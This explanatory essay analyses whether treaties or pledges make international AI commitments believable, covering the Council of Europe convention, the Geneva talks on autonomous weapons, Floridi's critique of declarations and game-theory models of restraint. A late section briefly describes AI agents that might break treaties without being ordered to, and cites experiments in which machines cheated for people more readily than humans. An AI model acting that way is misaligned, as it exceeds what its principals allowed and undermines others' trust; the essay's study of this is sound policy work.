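The Council of Europe's Framework Convention opened for signature in September 2024. By eucrim's count, 16 countries and the European Union signed in the first year. Only four more countries signed in the second year, most recently Albania in June 2026, according to the Council of Europe (2026). The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* still listed 21 signatories in late October 2026. They include the United States, Britain, Canada and Japan, but not China.

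Only the European Union had ratified the convention by then, on May 15, 2026. It needs four more ratifications, followed by a waiting period of at least three months, ending on the first day of a month. Even if four governments ratified in December 2026, the convention would not enter into force until April 1, 2027.

The convention's main rules cover public authorities and companies acting for them. For other companies, the text published by the Council of the EU requires each party to "address risks" and to declare how it will do so. The European Union, the only party to ratify so far, had little left to do because it declared that it would meet this requirement through its AI Act, adopted in 2024. Norway chose to apply the convention's principles to companies directly, and Ukraine promised "other appropriate measures". The convention does not cover national defense.

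The convention looks like the shallow kind of treaty that Downs and colleagues described, which attracts parties that already comply. It may have more effect later, for instance by making it awkward for the European Union to repeal parts of the AI Act. For now, a partner can learn far more about how European governments will treat AI companies from the AI Act, which provides for fines, than from the convention.

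In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang announced China's proposal for another institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization, with Shanghai as its likely headquarters. The announcement created no legal obligations, but governments normally found such organizations by treaty, and the charter then binds the states that ratify it. However, a binding charter can require members only to pay dues and follow the voting rules, in which case joining would not legally commit them to any limit on AI.

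### Five days in Geneva over one verb

The best evidence that governments care whether commitments are legally binding comes from the talks on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. States have discussed these weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Members of this treaty can add protocols on particular weapons, but only by consensus, so any one of them can block a protocol.

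Between 2024 and 2026 a group of government experts spent 30 days in formal meetings on autonomous weapons. Their mandate, according to a UN transcript, was to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", which left open whether it would be binding. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, wanted a binding instrument by the end of 2026, but by the spring the chair of the talks, Robert in den Bosch, expected governments to miss that deadline, ThePrint reported. In September more than 70 states said they were willing to start negotiating a binding text in November, according to *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (2026) by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such a treaty.

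At the November conference, a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the wording then changed. An early revision called for a text that would mix legally binding rules with voluntary ones, though it still treated a protocol as the expected outcome. A later revision dropped that expectation. At about two in the morning on the last night, it proposed only to negotiate an instrument that would include prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to the words "negotiate", "prohibitions" and "restrictions". By 3:30 the states had agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

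The experts now have a mandate for 2027 and 2028, and governments will decide the text's legal form once it is drafted. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the United States preferred voluntary norms and that Russia considered existing law sufficient, while campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding text or were open to one. The Swiss government, whose ambassador presided, called the result a significant step forward. The ICRC (2026), the Red Cross body that promotes the laws of war, regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate for a binding instrument.

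Realists have some trouble explaining this. If a treaty were only words, Russia would have had little reason to resist the word "negotiate", and the majority little reason to spend a week asking for it. Both sides behaved as if binding rules would restrict them, or at least embarrass a state that broke the rules. A realist could answer that the fight was partly over content, since "prohibitions and restrictions" describes what the rules would do, not whether they bind. Refusing is also easy under a consensus rule, so even a small worry about future criticism could explain it. The states that might have been bound against their wishes were the ones with a veto, as Mearsheimer would predict.

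Russia and the United States were deciding only whether to start negotiating, so neither could blame its refusal on a hard ratification fight. Other governments can reasonably conclude that both want to stay free to build weapons that the majority would restrict.

### Signs that pledges changed expectations

If pledges have an effect of their own, AI declarations should have changed what governments do or what others expect of them. There is some evidence that they have, but most of it could be explained another way.

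Britain and the United States both announced AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models, during the week of the Bletchley summit. The announcements came at the same time as the declaration, so the declaration can't have caused them. The summit probably gave both governments a deadline for finishing their plans. There is a stronger case that the Seoul summit produced results. Ten countries and the European Union agreed there to link their institutes, and a network of them started work that November.

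The network also shows how little a pledge can protect. No government had promised to keep its institute as it was, so Britain broke no promise in 2025 when it renamed its institute the AI Security Institute, nor did the United States when it turned its own into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The network later dropped "safety" from its name as well. Yet the members kept cooperating, and the November 2026 declaration gives the network a role in making evaluation results comparable across countries.

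Later texts also build selectively on earlier ones. The November declaration credits the companies' Seoul commitments and the Hiroshima process, through which the Group of Seven (G7) industrial democracies wrote a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers in 2023. It does not mention Bletchley, the 2025 Paris statement or New Delhi. The texts it builds on are the ones that specified actions for developers. In 2025, about 20 companies and other organizations published reports on how they follow the Hiroshima code, under a scheme run by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

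Outsiders treat some of these pledges as commitments and check whether governments keep them. The G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto grades each member on selected summit promises, including some on AI. A government gets +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance and −1 for none. The grades give journalists something to report, but like other compliance records, they don't show whether a promise changed what a government did. A government that promises to fund AI research it already planned to fund still gets +1 when it does so.

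Critics have also used a pledge against a company that made it. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of violating its Seoul commitments by releasing its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March without promptly publishing details of its safety tests. Google replied that it was honoring the commitments. The written promise was not legally binding, but the accusation would have been much weaker without it. Governments have been harder to criticize in this way. Critics of the summits have more often accused them of promising nothing than of breaking promises.

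### Floridi's argument that declarations wear out

Floridi expects each new AI declaration to have less influence than the one before, rather than many small changes in expectations adding up to a large one. He compares issuing more declarations to a central bank printing money without any growth in output. After ten or twenty, he thinks another may do harm, because it reminds everyone that nothing binding has followed. By 2019, researchers had already found 84 documents with AI ethics principles.

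Floridi calls this the crying wolf effect, although in his version the wolf is real every time, whereas Aesop's boy lies about it. The villagers stop coming because nobody ever does anything about the wolf. Floridi cites research by Shlomo Breznitz in which people paid less attention to repeated warnings when nothing followed.

Floridi describes three problems with non-binding AI declarations. People stop noticing them when every summit is called historic. People also come to see the process as theater, and may lose trust in other kinds of technology regulation. Finally, states and companies sign the declarations and carry on as before, because their incentives haven't changed. He thinks some states and companies deliberately encourage weak declarations because having many competing sets of principles helps them avoid binding rules.

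Well-informed groups such as companies, officials and campaigners notice that nothing follows the declarations and become skeptical. Voters hear about the activity and assume that someone is in charge, which reduces the pressure for real rules. Floridi considers this worse than having no declarations. His examples include Robodebt, an unlawful automated scheme that wrongly pursued welfare recipients for debts in Australia, which had formally adopted AI ethics principles.

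He does not reject soft law as such. His target is what he calls substitutive soft law, which takes the place of binding rules. He contrasts it with iterative soft law, which leads toward them. Four features are meant to help a negotiator tell which kind a draft is:

- an expiry date or a review clause
- a statement that the text prepares the way for a binding one, with a timetable
- specific responsibilities for identifiable actors
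- a duty to monitor or report, however small

Floridi thinks a text with none of these is almost certainly substitutive. He puts the Bletchley, Seoul, Paris and New Delhi texts in that category, along with a 2021 UNESCO recommendation. The OECD's AI principles are his one partial exception, because members review each other's progress and the principles influenced the AI Act.

The November 2026 declaration does better than the summit texts, though not on the features that point toward a treaty.

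| Feature | What the November 2026 declaration contains | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expiry date or review clause | Nothing, not even a date for the next meeting | Absent |
| Timetable to a binding text | Nothing at the international level, though it calls for clear national rules on liability | Absent |
| Named responsibilities | Separate duties for policy makers and developers, without deadlines | Mostly present |
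| Monitoring or reporting | A promise to publish evaluation results, but no duty to report on compliance with the declaration | Partly present |

Floridi's test does not give a clear answer for a text like this. The declaration has some of the features, so the rule about texts with none of them does not apply. But he also says a text needs all of them to be iterative, and by that standard the missing timetable alone makes the declaration substitutive. The Geneva mandate on autonomous weapons is similar. It has a two-year schedule and a group responsible for the work, but no commitment that the result will be binding.

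### Doubts about the argument

Floridi explains why credibility might fall but does not measure it. He has no survey or market price showing that people trust the New Delhi Declaration less than the Bletchley Declaration. A simple calculation suggests that any loss of credibility depends heavily on what observers expected beforehand.

Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that AI declarations are leading to a treaty, and that if they are, each declaration has a 30% chance of producing a binding text before the next one. Five declarations have now passed without a binding text. The chance of that is 17% if the process is leading to a treaty and 100% if it is not, so the observer should lower the initial estimate from 50% to about 14%. But treaties are slow, and a 5% chance per declaration may be more realistic. In that case, the estimate should fall only to about 44%.

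Floridi considers a "growing pains" version of this objection, based on the fact that states took from 1945 to 1968 to agree on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. He replies that AI moves much faster than nuclear technology, and that powerful actors have reasons to keep the rules weak indefinitely. Both points are fair, and the events in Geneva support the second. They make it more likely that a treaty will come too late, but they do not show that declarations are the obstacle, since in Geneva two governments with vetoes stood in the way.

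The same conference offers more support for his claim that soft law displaces binding law. The United States could present voluntary norms as an alternative to a treaty, and governments that want no rules usually find it easier to propose weak ones than to admit they want none. This may not have mattered much, because Russia blocked the stronger wording without relying on voluntary norms.

Some of Floridi's examples fit his test poorly. He calls the OECD principles arguably iterative, although they have no timetable for moving to a binding text, which is one of the features he considers necessary. He describes Europe's 2018 data protection regulation as the product of decades of non-binding frameworks, but it replaced a 1995 directive that was already law, and the Council of Europe had opened a binding convention on the subject in 1981. He also says that UNESCO's recommendation has no monitoring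 mechanism, but it contains a section on monitoring, and UNESCO asks governments to report on it every four years. This does not make the recommendation effective, but it shows that a reporting duty can easily be added to a text and overlooked.

Floridi says his argument would fail if successive declarations made binding agreements more likely. The evidence on this is thin. The Framework Convention's definition of an AI system is based on the OECD's, so earlier soft law saved its negotiators some work. But they began in 2022 and finished a few days before the Seoul summit, so the summit declarations cannot have contributed much. Progress on autonomous weapons has been slow. The experts adopted non-binding principles in 2019, moved on to elements of an instrument, and will now draft one, which may still not be binding.

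Another, simpler explanation for why the summit texts weakened after Seoul is that the American government changed in January 2025. At the Paris summit three weeks later, the new administration was openly hostile to international rules on AI. A treaty would have been vulnerable to the same change. The United States signed the Framework Convention under Biden in September 2024 but has not ratified it.

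Floridi's argument is more about enforcement than legal form. He compares AI declarations to human rights treaties, drawing on Oona Hathaway's contested finding that some governments treated people worse after ratifying such treaties. Those treaties were binding, and Hathaway attributed the result to weak enforcement at home. If people lose faith in promises that aren't kept, they should also lose faith in treaties that nobody enforces.

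## Whether a treaty could make promises about powerful AI believable

In existing AI agreements, governments mostly commit to things they were already willing to do. A promise about much more powerful systems could be far harder to keep, because a state that broke it might gain a lasting advantage over its rivals. Researchers who study such promises have written less about their legal form than about how a state could deter cheating or make it impossible.

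### Four kinds of cost

*Decoding Intentions* (2023), a policy brief by Imbrie, Daniels and Toner for CSET, a Georgetown University research center, applies the theory of costly signals to AI. It covers Fearon's tying hands and sunk costs, as well as two kinds of cost that the political scientist Kai Quek analyzed in 2021. An installment cost comes later whatever the state does, like the upkeep of a military base abroad. A reducible cost comes at the start, but the state can recover some of it later by acting as it said it would. Quek's example is a bomb shelter, which is expensive to build but makes a later war less costly, so building one makes a threat to fight more believable.

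| Kind of cost | When the state pays | Does it depend on what the state does later? | Example in AI policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tying hands | Later | Yes, the state pays only if it breaks its word | A public commitment to test AI models |
| Sunk cost | Now | No | Large test facilities |
| Installment cost | Later | No | Continuing checks on AI systems and on chips in data centers |
| Reducible cost | Now | Yes, the state recovers some of it by keeping its word | Investment in AI models that are easier to interpret |

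The brief defines a costly signal as one whose sender loses something if it backs down. This definition fits tying hands best, since a state loses a sunk cost whether or not it backs down. Some of the brief's examples also fit the definition only loosely. For instance, a developer benefits from a more interpretable model whether or not its government keeps any promise.

Imbrie and colleagues also warn that signals can fail to work as intended. When the United States promotes "democratic AI", for instance, it may alienate partners with other values and invite charges of hypocrisy. Private companies lead much of the innovation in AI, and their interests may differ from their home government's, so a rival may wonder whether the government can keep its promises.

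### A promise not to use overwhelming power

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask whether the United States could prevent a rival from attacking it over powerful AI by credibly promising not to threaten its rivals' survival. They use "powerful AI" for systems that outperform humans at most or all cognitive tasks. Some people think the first country to build such systems could gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning that it could get its way in every field and keep that position indefinitely. Patell and Guest doubt that such an advantage is possible, but a rival that feared for its survival might still attack first, even at the risk of nuclear war.

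In their model, the rival cannot tell whether the American government is restrained or aggressive. The government sends a signal, and the rival decides whether to start a preventive war. If the rival doesn't attack, the United States gains the decisive advantage and chooses whether to use it. A restrained government would gain nothing by using it, while an aggressive one would win a prize. In the basic version of the model, a promise backed by a penalty restrains both kinds of government only if the penalty is at least as large as the prize. Otherwise an aggressive government would make the promise and break it once it had the advantage.

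Patell and Guest call the first difficulty the power shift problem. AI may increase what a state could gain by breaking its promise while reducing what other states can do about it. The numbers in the table are invented.

| Situation of the promising state | Gain from breaking the promise | Loss from breaking a pledge | Loss from breaking a treaty | Which promise holds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
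| Today | 3 | 4 | 10 | Both |
| Well ahead in AI | 6 | 3 | 8 | Treaty only |
| Decisive advantage | 60 | 1 | 2 | Neither |

Making the commitment a treaty matters only in the middle row. A rival that expects the state to reach the last row has little reason to trust even a treaty that the state would keep today.

There are good reasons to expect the penalty for breaking a promise to shrink. Other states usually punish a promise-breaker in later dealings, but a country with a decisive advantage might no longer need those dealings. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, particularly if the United States gained from it. Patell and Guest still think some penalty would remain, because a country might prefer prospering as an admired leader to ruling as a tyrant. They also cite a 2025 survey experiment from which Takei concluded that the prospect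 of damage to a state's reputation can make its assurances credible. But they doubt reputation would be enough by itself.

### When leaders or their aims change

The second difficulty, the type shift problem, is that a restrained government may become aggressive. Voters may replace it, or its members may change their minds as they get close to overwhelming power. Nobody in office has ever held that much power, so officials' records are a poor guide to how they would use it.

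Suppose the rival would lose 20 from a preventive war and 100 from an attack by an all-powerful United States. Even if a signal has completely convinced the rival that today's leaders are restrained, the rival will hold back only if the chance that a later government turns aggressive is at most 20%. If each of the next two governments has a 12% chance of turning aggressive, the chance that at least one does is about 23%, so the rival attacks.

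This calculation assumes that aggressive leaders would use their advantage. If the penalty outweighed even their gain, a change of leaders would do no harm. The type shift problem is therefore most serious when the power shift has already made the penalty too small.

### Why paying up front proves little

In Lisa Martin's model of institutions, the right burden on members could keep unreliable states out while reliable ones still joined. Patell and Guest find no such burden in their case, because an aggressive state gains more from being trusted than a restrained one does.

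Suppose that the United States would also lose 20 in a war, and that an aggressive government values dominance at 60. A restrained government would avoid the loss by winning the rival's trust, so it would give up as much as 20 for that trust. An aggressive government would avoid the same loss and later gain 60, so it would give up as much as 80. If sending the signal means giving up 15, both would send it, and the rival would learn nothing. If it means giving up 50, only the aggressive government would send it, so the signal could hardly reassure the rival.

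Installment costs fail for the same reason, because the state will bear them whether or not it keeps its promise. Continuing inspections may still be worthwhile, but mainly because they could reveal a breach.

Spending money could still help under this argument. Patell and Guest suggest that voters might be angrier at a leader who broke a promise after the country had paid heavily for it. In that case, the sunk cost would also tie the government's hands.

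### Deposits and technical limits

A reducible cost gives the state something to lose besides its reputation. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could place money or other assets in escrow with an independent third party and forfeit them if it broke its promise. The deposit would still have to be worth at least as much as the prize.

If the third party returned the deposit on a fixed date, an aggressive government could wait for that date. The authors therefore like the idea of keeping many AI chips in a country where the United States has little control. American users could still use them remotely, so the deposit could stay there indefinitely, and the host might seize or destroy the chips after a breach.

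The size of the deposit is a harder problem. A sum that looks enormous today might be trivial to a country that powerful AI had made much richer. The deposit could grow with the economy, but one large enough to restrain an aggressive government might be more than any Congress would approve. A country with overwhelming power might also take its property back by force, although it would have to act before the host could destroy the property.

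The most complete solution would be to make the attack impossible, which Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee. For example, developers might build AI systems that cannot design certain weapons or that always refuse to, although they cannot yet make systems refuse reliably. A rival would also need to know that the United States had no secret systems, and that its permitted systems would not produce dangerous inventions or help build a successor without these limits.

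Weapons could have limits too. One proposal is "active shields" that can fire only after an enemy attacks, though both sides would have reason to try to fool the sensors. A simpler device could disable a weapon that crossed a certain border. Or a first strike could automatically cut the power to important military data centers.

The Iran nuclear deal is a partial precedent for an automatic penalty. If a participant reported serious non-performance, UN sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. The deal itself was non-binding, but a Security Council resolution gave the penalty legal force. Negotiators can therefore attach a binding penalty to a pledge without making the whole pledge a treaty.

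Patell and Guest think it very unlikely that the United States would accept deposits or automatic penalties of this kind today. They present these measures as options for a time when preventive war seems much more likely.

### Reassuring a rival that is unsure

In their hardest case, the rival is confident that the United States will gain a decisive advantage and will want to use it. Real governments would probably doubt at least one of these. They might also expect the advantage to be temporary, in which case the promise would only need to hold until they caught up.

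Under uncertainty, a modest improvement in credibility can be enough to prevent war. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 70% chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 60% chance that the United States would get one if so, and a 60% chance that it would then attack. Multiplying these gives the rival about a 25% chance of being attacked. If being attacked means a loss of 100 and preventive war a loss of 20, as before, the rival's expected loss from waiting is about 25, so it goes to war.

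If a pledge lowered the last of those chances to 50%, the expected loss would be 21, and the rival would still attack. If a treaty lowered it to 45%, the expected loss would be about 19, and the rival would wait. A promise therefore doesn't have to be fully believable to prevent an attack. The difference between the pledge and the treaty matters here only because the rival was already close to indifferent between attacking and waiting. A rival that began with more doubts would not have attacked even without a promise.

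Martin and Kelly (2026) are more optimistic about the incentives. In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, they argue that mutual restraint in developing the most advanced AI is the rational choice for both the United States and China. If that means neither would gain by cheating while the other held back, a pledge may be enough. But neither government can be sure that the other sees the payoffs that way, so both may want a firmer commitment.

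The temptation to break a promise also depends on how much the promise covers. *A Problem-Solving Approach to International AI Governance* (2026) recommends separate international regimes for specific problems, such as autonomous weapons, over one regime for all of AI. A state would usually gain less by breaking a narrow agreement than by breaking a general limit on AI, so an ordinary penalty would be more likely to deter it.

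### What treaty form would add

Of the four kinds of cost, putting a promise in a treaty mainly adds tied hands and sometimes a sunk cost. The power shift problem weakens the tied hands. The other means of making a promise believable depend on what the parties agree to do, and they can agree to most of it in a non-binding pledge.

| Means of making the promise believable | What treaty form adds | Could a pledge have it too? |
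| --- | --- | --- |
| Tying hands | Probably some reputation cost, and a right to countermeasures | Partly, through public vows |
| Sunk cost | A ratification fight, where the constitution requires a vote | Yes, if the government sought a vote anyway |
| Installment cost | Nothing, unless the text requires dues, reports or inspections | Yes |
| Reducible cost | Nothing without a deposit | Yes, if the holder has a legal right to keep the deposit |
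| Technical limits | Nothing directly | Yes |

Ratification may help more with the type shift problem than with the power shift problem. If two-thirds of the senators voting approve a treaty, a rival learns that the promise has support beyond the current president's party. That support is evidence about how future leaders may behave, even if the president won the vote easily.

Many of the nearer-term measures that Patell and Guest propose are domestic. Congress could require the president to consult it before a first strike with AI-derived weapons. It could also tighten the rules on covert action, which let a president who gave no advance notice inform the intelligence committees "in a timely fashion", with no fixed deadline. Presidents could appoint military leaders with a record of restraint. None of these steps requires a treaty, but a treaty that obliged the United States to keep such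 laws would make repealing them a breach, which might deter a later government.

### How treaty proposals deal with exit and enforcement

Proposed treaties on advanced AI usually limit its development, whereas Patell and Guest focus on its use. A working limit on development would avoid their hardest case, because no state would gain a decisive advantage. A state would then be tempted to cheat in secret because it might succeed. If cheating had a 10% chance of success and success were worth 60, cheating would be worth 6 on average. Under today's penalties from the first table, a state would break a pledge (penalty 4) but not a treaty (penalty 10). If other states noticed only half of all breaches, the expected penalty under the treaty would fall to 5, and the state would break the treaty too.

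In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) considers a treaty in which the NATO countries and China cap the computing power that developers may use to train a model. Finke assumes that members cannot shut down each other's AI facilities, so their main reason to comply is to protect their reputations. Reputation is most valuable if countries with advanced AI still gain from trading with countries that lack it, which Finke considers uncertain. The power shift problem therefore applies even to a treaty meant to prevent the shift, because a country that gains advanced AI may have less need for a good reputation.

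The agreement would last five years. During that time a new organization would propose conditions for relaxing the cap. If members could not agree on them, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. Extraordinary events would let a member withdraw sooner, with four months' notice. Finke chose that notice period partly because the fastest construction of a leading AI data center so far took about four months. A member that saw an outsider start building one could therefore leave in time to stay ahead.

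Four months' notice of withdrawal is fairly short, at the 28th percentile among 86 international agreements that Koremenos and Nau studied. The first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty required six months and the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty two years, though New START required only three months. A longer period would give the remaining members more warning, but it could also keep them bound to the treaty if an outsider caught up.

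An exit clause lowers confidence that the cap will last, because a state can leave without breaking the law or facing the penalty for a breach. But it may raise confidence that members are complying, since a state that wants to resume development can leave openly instead of cheating. Finke similarly argues that members are more likely to violate an agreement that restricts their sovereignty too much. Finke would leave out the exit clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of building advanced AI.

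A fixed term weakens an agreement as its end approaches, because members have less future cooperation to lose by cheating. Finke adds that developers who expect the agreement to lapse could use the remaining time to prepare to expand rapidly.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a treaty covering models trained with more than a certain amount of computation. Government institutes would test these models, and if they found an unacceptable risk, the member state would have to make sure that development paused. Inspectors could visit data centers, and officials would track sales and shipments of chips. The paper describes American and Chinese membership as essential.

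They prefer a treaty because the risks are severe and cross borders. That explains why governments should want a strong commitment, but not why others would believe it. Each member remains responsible for pausing its own developers, so a government that wanted its leading company to continue could refuse to act, and the others would have to find a way to punish it.

Losing access to markets could serve as a penalty. Scholefield and colleagues describe a proposal by Robert Trager and others in which an international body would certify countries that meet safety standards, and certified countries would restrict trade in AI products with the rest. Trager and his colleagues note that states can reach agreements of this kind without a treaty. The penalty would still do little to restrain a country that had become strong enough not to need those markets.

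### AI agents that refuse to break a treaty

AI could make promises less believable, including those in treaties. *Treaty-Following AI* (Maas and Olasunkanmi, 2025) considers AI agents that carry out tasks for a government on their own. An agent that was loyal to its government but indifferent to law might break a treaty without being ordered to. Other countries could not easily tell whether someone had ordered the breach, so even an honest government would struggle to prove its good faith.

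Human officials sometimes refuse illegal orders or tell the press about them, and they may fear prosecution. AI agents would have fewer reasons to refuse. Maas and Olasunkanmi cite experiments in which people asked either humans or machines to cheat for them, and the machines complied much more often.

They propose building agents that follow instructions except when doing so would violate a chosen treaty. Before acting, such an agent would look for relevant provisions and interpret them. If the text was unclear, it could consult other legal sources or the rulings of a tribunal attached to the treaty. It would then estimate the risk of a breach and refuse to act if that risk was higher than the parties had agreed to accept.

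If this worked, states could keep some promises almost automatically, with less intrusive inspections. It might also help with promises to share AI's future benefits, which a leading country could otherwise abandon once the others were too weak to object.

Such agents are not yet reliable enough. In one experiment, AI-written arguments entered anonymously in a 2025 international law competition received average to superior scores, but the judges found their legal analysis weak. In another experiment, language models correctly described how to identify a rule of customary law but then failed to use that method. States would also need to check that their partners' agents followed the treaty and that nobody had retrained them since. Unless the agreement covered every government department, a state could give the forbidden task to an agent in a department it left out.

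An agent of this kind would refuse because its developers built it to, so two governments could train their agents to follow a pledge that isn't legally binding. A treaty has some practical advantages, since lawyers have established rules for interpreting treaties and a tribunal could settle disputes, but a pledge could adopt the same rules and name an arbitrator. In either case, a government determined to break its word could switch off its agents and use others.

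Koh and Walton (2026), in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call*, argue that technology leaders' warnings about AI demand urgent international legal efforts. But a treaty could take years to negotiate, and the technical limits that might support a quicker pledge are not ready either. Patell and Guest cite an estimate that one of these, chips with built-in controls on their use, could take several years to develop. Governments would need to have the limits or penalties in place before one country pulled far ahead, because that country would then have much less reason to accept them.
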